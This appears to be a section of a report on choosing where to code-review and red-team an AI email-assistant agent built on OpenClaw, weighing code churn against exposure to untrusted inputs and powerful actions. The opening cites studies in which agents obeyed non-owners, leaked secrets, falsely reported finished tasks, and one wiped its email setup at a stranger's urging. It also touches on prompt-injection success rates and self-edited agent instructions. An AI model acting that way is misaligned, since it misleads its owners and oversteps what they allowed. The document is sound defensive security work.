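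Shapira (2026) reports at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Shapira also counts six cases of safe behaviour. The aim was to show that such failures can happen, so these numbers do not estimate how often they do.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting mail. After the researcher kept asking, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, checked twice that the researcher agreed, and used its access to the computer to do so. It then lost access to its mail. The agent should have asked its owner for confirmation, not the researcher. The case also shows that removing a tool does not always make an agent safer,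 because with a delete tool this one might have removed a single message instead of doing something much more drastic.

Another failure looked more like an ordinary bug. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They revised the instruction over several days and finally limited the agent to unread emails. Shapira and colleagues compare this to debugging, except that they fixed the problem by changing the wording. Some failures in the same experiment came from the code. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10 fixed the problem.

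The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt on every turn. An agent's behaviour could therefore change during a conversation, and the change would not appear in OpenClaw's public code history.

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, objects that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad command-line access and then presented the results as "what users get out of the box". In a reply published by OpenClaw, Steinberger also points to OpenClaw's assumption of one trusted person per agent, which the study did not follow.

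Much of this objection is fair. The paper states that the agents had no restrictions on tool use, unlike in OpenClaw's default settings, and that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. The paper therefore can't show how often a normally configured agent would fail. Steinberger's complaint that there was no sandboxing is only partly right, because the virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, though not each agent's mail and files.

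The objection also fits the idea that exposure and privilege drive these failures. If the default settings would have prevented them, the same code is safe or unsafe depending on who can talk to the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. Researchers could test this by repeating the attacks on two groups of agents that differ only in their settings.

### Wider churn or wider exposure

Counting more things as changes could rescue the bug-and-change rule. A team could log every new prompt, tool description, model version and permission, then treat whatever changed most as the most likely place for a failure. The repeated email replies fit this idea well, since the failure followed a new instruction and ended when the researchers reworded it. The large difference between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 in the same program also fits, because switching models would appear in the log.

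The size of a change to a prompt or model is hard to measure because there is no unit comparable to lines of code. Churn is useful in ordinary software partly because changing 500 lines usually gives programmers more chances to make a mistake than changing five. But a developer may rewrite a page of a prompt about the assistant's tone with little effect, while replacing one model name affects every path from input to action. The team could instead run the same tests before and after each change and see how much the behaviour differs. They would then be predicting from the test results, and using the log only to decide when to run the tests.

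The log would also omit some changes, such as a model provider adjusting a filter, a user turning on a riskier mode, or an agent rewriting its own instructions. A failure can also occur without any such change. The stronger attacker defeated Opus 5 in the coding scenarios because the attacks had improved, not because the code or prompts had got worse.

The opposing view is that failures depend on what the agent can read and do, regardless of recent changes. This explains why an unchanged product can fail when someone invents a better attack, why "Act without asking" turns a high-severity flaw into a critical one, and why the same instruction is more dangerous to an agent that strangers can message.

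However, how often an agent fails depends on its model and safeguards as well as its exposure. In Wei and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, the attack success rate ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the model, even though the inputs and tools stayed the same. Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced the rate in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4% while the agent kept its browser access. An agent that can read anything and do anything may still be fairly safe if its model rarely follows planted instructions, though any failure could do serious damage.

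The experiments support using exposure to judge where failures can occur and how much damage they can do. Changes to the model, the prompt or the safeguards are better treated as a sign that earlier test results may no longer hold. The evidence for ranking components by churn in a broader sense is much weaker, mainly because the experiments compare different models, programs and settings, and none tracks one product's failures through a long series of ordinary updates.

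A team could collect that evidence from its own product by logging every change for six months and attacking the agent every week with a fixed set of attacks and a new set. If the agent failed against the fixed attacks more often after changes of all kinds, including those that gave it no new input or action, that would support the wider form of the churn explanation. If failures rose mainly when the agent gained an input, an action or a permission, exposure would be the better explanation. Weeks without changes would show how much the results vary by chance, and the new attacks would show how much attackers had improved. The provider's model and filters would have to stay the same during the weeks without changes, or the team might mistake the effect of a provider change for chance.

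## Choosing what to review and red-team

The developers of the email assistant have to decide what to review before the next release, when they won't yet have six months of test results to help them. They don't have time to read everything, and coding agents are adding to the code waiting for review. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026.

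### Flaws found per hour

Effort-aware ranking orders components by how many flaws reviewers expect to find per hour. A component with two expected flaws that takes four hours to review (0.5 an hour) comes before one with five expected flaws that takes 20 hours (0.25 an hour). The goal is to find as many flaws as possible before the reviewers' time runs out, so mistakes near the bottom of the list don't matter if nobody gets that far.

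Researchers usually measure this at a fixed share of the total effort. Recall@20%, which *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) recommends as the most practical measure, is the share of defective modules that reviewers have found after 20% of the effort. The cut-off is only a convention, as *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) points out. Another common measure, P_opt, compares the ranking with a perfect one by plotting the flaws found against the effort spent:

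P_opt = 1 − area between the perfect ranking's curve and the tested ranking's curve

Studies rarely have records of review time, so they often use lines of code instead. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) describes one such measure. Lines of code are a crude substitute because 200 lines of permission logic may take longer to check than 2,000 lines of page layout. They also ignore the time reviewers need to understand each new file. In an example from *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019), 40 of a project's 2,000 modules are defective. With 20% of the effort, reviewers get through 600 modules and find 10 of the 40. If they needed ten minutes to get oriented in each module, that alone would take 100 hours.

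Tran and colleagues apply the same idea to single commits. They count how many vulnerable commits developers would find by inspecting the riskiest 5% to 20%. This measure treats a two-line commit and a 2,000-line commit as equal work.

### Six components and a 40-hour budget

Suppose the email assistant has six components that would take 64 hours to review, and the team has 40. The team can fill in the exposure columns by answering three questions that Zhang and colleagues asked at each trust boundary in OpenClaw. What attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary? What privileged operation follows? Which component stands between the two?

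| Component | Relative churn, last 30 days | Untrusted inputs | Powerful actions | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tool (new) | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Slack connector (new) | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Settings screen | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Attachment reader | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Mail-sending tool | 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Permission check | 0.01 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The permission check is two years old and almost nobody edits it. It controls whether the agent carries out direct commands, such as deleting files or running a program. Until last month only the logged-in user could give such commands, so there was no need to check who sent them. The new Slack connector passes it commands from anyone in a shared channel.

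Relative churn already takes effort into account to some extent. If review time grows with length, it is roughly proportional to the number of changed lines that reviewers cover per hour. The exposure score needs an explicit division by hours:

exposure score = untrusted inputs × powerful actions / review hours

combined score = exposure score × (1 + 2 × relative churn)

The second formula gives a completely rewritten component three times the weight of an unchanged one, close to the 2.9-fold difference that Ostrand and colleagues found between changed and unchanged files at AT&T. Weights from one product often fail in another, so the team should replace this weight once it has enough data of its own.

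| Component | Churn | Exposure score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Mail-sending tool | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Browser tool | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Slack connector | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Attachment reader | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Settings screen | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A team that ranks by churn would spend its 40 hours on the browser tool, the Slack connector and the settings screen. If it ranked by exposure, it would review the permission check, the mail-sending tool, the attachment reader and the browser tool. The combined score would give the same list as exposure, but with the Slack connector in place of the attachment reader.

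The permission check ranks last by churn but first by the other two scores. Before the Slack connector was added, the check had no untrusted inputs and an exposure score of zero, so the team would miss it by recalculating scores only for edited components. Whenever the product gains an input, the team has to update the score of everything that input can reach. The formula includes the "1 +" because multiplying exposure by churn alone would give the check a score of only 0.015, which would also hide it.

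How well each ranking works depends on where the flaws are. Suppose the product has 20 serious flaws and reviewers find every flaw in the components they read. The table shows the expected number found in 40 hours under three assumptions.

| Flaws occur in proportion to | Ranked by churn | Ranked by exposure | Ranked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code | 18.5 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| Inputs × actions | 4.3 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
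| Inputs × actions, weighted by churn | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.9 |

Reviewers who spent the 40 hours on randomly chosen code would find 12.5 on average. A team that selects code by churn or exposure alone does worse than that if the other factor is what matters, and much worse if it chose churn. The combined score beats random choice in all three cases, though it is not clearly the best in any. The size of these differences depends on the invented numbers. The reason to combine the two factors is that nobody has yet measured which assumption fits agent products.

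Like the earlier path count, the exposure score gives every action the same weight, so a team may want to count the most damaging ones more heavily.

### What developers did with a ranked list

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a bug-prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior. They had first shown volunteers the output of two existing algorithms, as Peters (2013) explains in a review with the same title. FixCache keeps a running list of the files most likely to have bugs, and the other algorithm ranks files by how many bugs developers have already fixed in them. The developers wanted to know why a file was on the list, cared most about files that were causing trouble now, and wanted a warning they could act on.

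Google's algorithm counted the bug fixes in each file and gave older fixes less weight. It listed the top 20 files, according to *Bug Prediction*, a survey chapter from Delft University of Technology. This made the reasoning obvious, but the tool did not tell developers what to do about a flagged file. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes the tool's author, who explained that the warning stayed even after developers improved a flagged file, because the file's bugs were still recent. The warnings also risked obscuring more useful ones, and Google turned the tool off.

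The trial measured behaviour, so it doesn't show that the rankings were wrong. The tool's author said the underlying algorithm had done fairly well when developers judged its choices, and some teams used their own reports to decide what to restructure. The author expected more from automated uses, such as choosing which tests to run first. The trial's result contrasts with a 2018 survey, cited in *Retrospective* (2025), in which over 90% of 395 practitioners said they were willing to adopt defect prediction. Stated willingness is weak evidence that people will use a tool.

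A security team that has reserved 40 hours is in a better position than Google's developers because it has already decided to act on the list. Each entry should still specify what to check. Instead of "high risk", an entry could read "Slack messages can now reach this code; confirm that it identifies the sender", which gives the reviewer a task.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a more recent trial at Meta that tested extra review for changes with high risk scores. The trial took 15,794 changes that a model had placed in the riskiest 5% and randomly assigned about half to a process with an extra reviewer and a warning that authors could bypass. In that group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from first submission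 to completion rose by only 0.45%.

Because the assignment was random, the new process very probably caused these differences. But none of the outcomes is a count of defects, and the model predicts production incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Reviewers also spent only about 1% more time on each change.

AI auditors can also follow a ranked list. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 before the search began. A file of constants would get a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or authenticates users might get a 5. Agents then worked down the list, each on a different file. This is close to ranking by exposure and privilege, and it needs no change history, so a team could use it on a component the day it is written.

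### Agent-specific scanning rules

A team can also use scanners to choose where to look within a component. Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit, a set of rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. The rules look for patterns that occur in agents, such as a folder name that is added to the system prompt without being sanitized. The researchers based the rules on 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 1, 2026, and tested them once on 217 later ones.

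| Scanner | Recall with standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The gain is large, and the rules did about as well on the later advisories as on those the researchers had learned from. However, a scanner got credit if it flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, so some hits may have been warnings about other problems.

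When Zhang and colleagues ran the scanners on OpenClaw's whole codebase as it stood on June 5, most of the findings they checked were false positives. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each, and only 3 of each 25 matched the problem the rule described, a precision of 12%. The sample was small, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that. It is probably lower for the full list, because the sample was spread across the rules, and the rules that produced the most findings had no correct ones in the sample.

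Reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take 579 hours at ten minutes per finding. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one for sandboxes that are off by default. A team with 40 hours could run the narrow rules on everything and the broad ones only on its highest-ranked components.

The rules were weakest on incomplete blocklists, where Semgrep's recall was 37.5% and CodeQL's 50%. A scanner has nothing to match when the mistake is a missing entry, so a person or a model that understands the list's purpose has to review it.

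Language models may reduce the triage work. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares AI auditors by how many findings a person must read to reach a vulnerability. The best one, Creed, infers what the programmer assumed and checks whether the assumption holds. A person who read only its first finding for each function would have found 68% of the vulnerabilities. Reading three would have raised that to 72%, more than any other method achieved even with no limit on the findings read. In a sample of 50 first findings, 37 (74%) were real, compared with 12% for ClawAudit. However, the two tests used different code, and ClawAudit's covered an entire product.

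Teams should be careful about sorting such findings by the model's severity ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a check of 27 findings in which 14 had the wrong severity, 13 of them too high. Severity depends on who can reach the code and what the code is allowed to do, which is often impossible to tell from the source alone. The exposure columns in the example contain some of that information.

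### When to review code and when to red-team

Code review finds mistakes at a specific place in the code, such as the permission check that didn't verify who sent a command. Red-teaming can also reveal behavioural failures, but red-teamers may never try the one unusual file name that gets past a path check.

Reviewers and red-teamers need different lists, because reviewers work through components and red-teamers work through paths from an untrusted input to a powerful action. In the example, the path from Slack messages to the six direct commands belongs near the top of the red team's list. Outsiders cannot reach the settings screen, so it does not belong on that list.

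The evidence on churn, exposure and agent behaviour suggests different triggers for each.

| Change to the product | Code review | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| New untrusted input | The connector and every older check it can reach | That input against each powerful action |
| New tool or action | The tool, its argument checks and its permissions | Each existing input against the new action |
| Looser permission default | The code that applies the default | Every action that no longer needs approval |
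| New model | Code that interprets the model's output | The full set of fixed attacks, then new ones |
| Edited prompt or tool description | A second person reads the new text | Fixed attacks on the tools it affects |
| Large rewrite without new inputs or actions | The rewritten code | Fixed attacks only |

Skills and MCP servers from outside the company need the same treatment when their authors update them. The team should also schedule some red-teaming by date, because attackers improve even when the product doesn't change.

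Assembling a red team for every prompt edit would be unrealistic, but running a fixed set of attacks automatically takes little effort. OpenClaw already runs end-to-end tests of the agent on every pull request, and a team could add attacks to tests like these.

Small test sets can give false reassurance. If attacks succeed 2% of the time and a new prompt doubles that to 4%, the team would need about 1,140 independent attempts on each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 attempts on each, it would expect two successes with the old prompt and four with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small set is still good at catching large changes, such as a model swap that raises the rate from 2% to 20%.

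### Random choices and a log of hours

A team that reviews only the components its score ranks highest can't tell whether the score works, because it never looks for flaws in the others. Using part of the review budget on randomly chosen components gives the team a basis for comparison.

In the example, the team could use the combined score to choose the permission check, the mail-sending tool and the browser tool, which together take 28 hours. Each of the other three components takes 12 hours, so the team could choose one of them at random. Compared with always choosing the Slack connector, it would find on average 1.7 fewer of the 20 flaws if flaws depend on the amount of changed code, 1.2 fewer if they depend on both factors, and no fewer if they depend on exposure alone. A larger product has more small components to choose from, so a team could spend a smaller share of its budget on random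 choices, perhaps a tenth.

Without the random choice, the team would never review the settings screen, because its exposure score is zero. If reviewers found several vulnerabilities there, the team would know that it had overlooked an input or underestimated churn. Finding none is also informative if reviewers spend enough time. After 30 hours on randomly chosen components without finding a flaw, they could be about 95% confident that they find, on average, fewer than one flaw per ten hours in such code.

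To compare the yields, the team needs a record of every session, including those in which it found nothing:

- the component and its version, and whether the team chose it by score or at random
- the hours spent, including time on false alarms and on setting up tests
- the method, and for red-teaming also the model, the attack set and the number of attempts
- the confirmed flaws, with their severity and type

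As with the Slack and Teams connectors, a fair comparison uses the same early stretch of work on each component, such as the first four hours. Differences based on small counts can also be due to chance. Finding three flaws in 4 hours on the permission check and three in 16 hours on the browser tool would suggest a fourfold difference in rate. But if the true rates were equal, at least three of the six flaws would still turn up in the permission check about one time in ten.

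The log can also improve the ranking while the work is under way. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that learns from each file reviewers inspect and then suggests the next one. On Firefox data, inspecting 10% of the files in the suggested order found 80% of the known vulnerabilities, and inspecting 20% found 95%. Because reviewers don't know how many flaws remain, the tool also estimates when to stop. Reviewers relying on that estimate would have inspected 30% of the files to reach 95%. These figures measure files inspected rather than reviewer hours, and a young agent product would give the tool far fewer examples to learn from.

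Fitting the weights to past flaws is also difficult because the team must first decide which old commits were security repairs. Tran and colleagues compared automatic ways of identifying these commits in OpenSSL. The results of two methods that used the same information had only 16 commits in common. One of these methods found 113 commits that no other method found, and the other found 145. A team can avoid this problem by recording security repairs as it makes them.

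### Gaming the score and fixing the design

Developers who know the formula can lower their score without making the product safer. If someone changes 500 lines in a 1,000-line file, relative churn is 0.5. Moving the same code into a 10,000-line file reduces it to about 0.05. Developers at Meta often reworked a change until its score fell below the risk threshold, which also spared them the extra reviewer. Paraspatki and colleagues interpret this as a real reduction in risk, and much of it may be, but their trial can't show whether the code became safer or only scored lower.

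Inaccurate records can also distort a score, even when no one intends to cheat. Boyter notes that some teams label new features as bug fixes, which would make their active code look like a trouble spot under Google's method. If a team didn't label its repairs, its code would look fine even if it had many bugs.

Flaws per hour is no safer as a target, because reviewers could report many trivial flaws or leave out unproductive hours. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the share of known vulnerabilities that a company has fixed. The share rises when developers fix more, but it also rises when they search less and so find fewer flaws. Sistany proposes publishing the scope and settings of the search alongside the share. For a review team, random reviews are a further check, because developers cannot prepare for them. Managers should also avoid using the scores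 to judge people.

Ranking components for review may be the wrong response when they share a flawed design. OpenClaw's messaging adapters had 13 identity flaws because each adapter had its own check. Suppose reviewing one adapter takes 10 hours. Reviewing all 15 would take 150 hours, and a 40-hour budget would cover only four. If a shared identity check takes 30 hours to build and test, and connecting each adapter to it takes two, moving all 15 to the shared check would take 60 hours. A sixteenth adapter would then need two hours of identity work instead of a new check and a new review.

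One mistake in a shared check would affect every adapter, but the check would also rank first by exposure, so reviewers would examine it closely. A redesign makes less sense when the flaws have little in common or the developers plan to replace the components soon.

Teams working through an ordinary repair queue tend to postpone this kind of work. Sistany argues that they clear easy fixes first, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately architectural, such as a trust boundary in the wrong place. Faster discovery can make the queue worse. Sistany cites Verizon data in which organisations fully fixed 38% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2024 and 26% in 2025, although they closed the ones they reached about as quickly as before. Those figures concern installing patches, not redesigning software, but they show that repair can fall behind.

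The developers of the email assistant can use the log of flaw types to notice a design problem early. If reviewers find that the Slack connector, the calendar connector and the browser tool all lack the same check, the team should stop working down the list and spend the remaining hours on a shared check.
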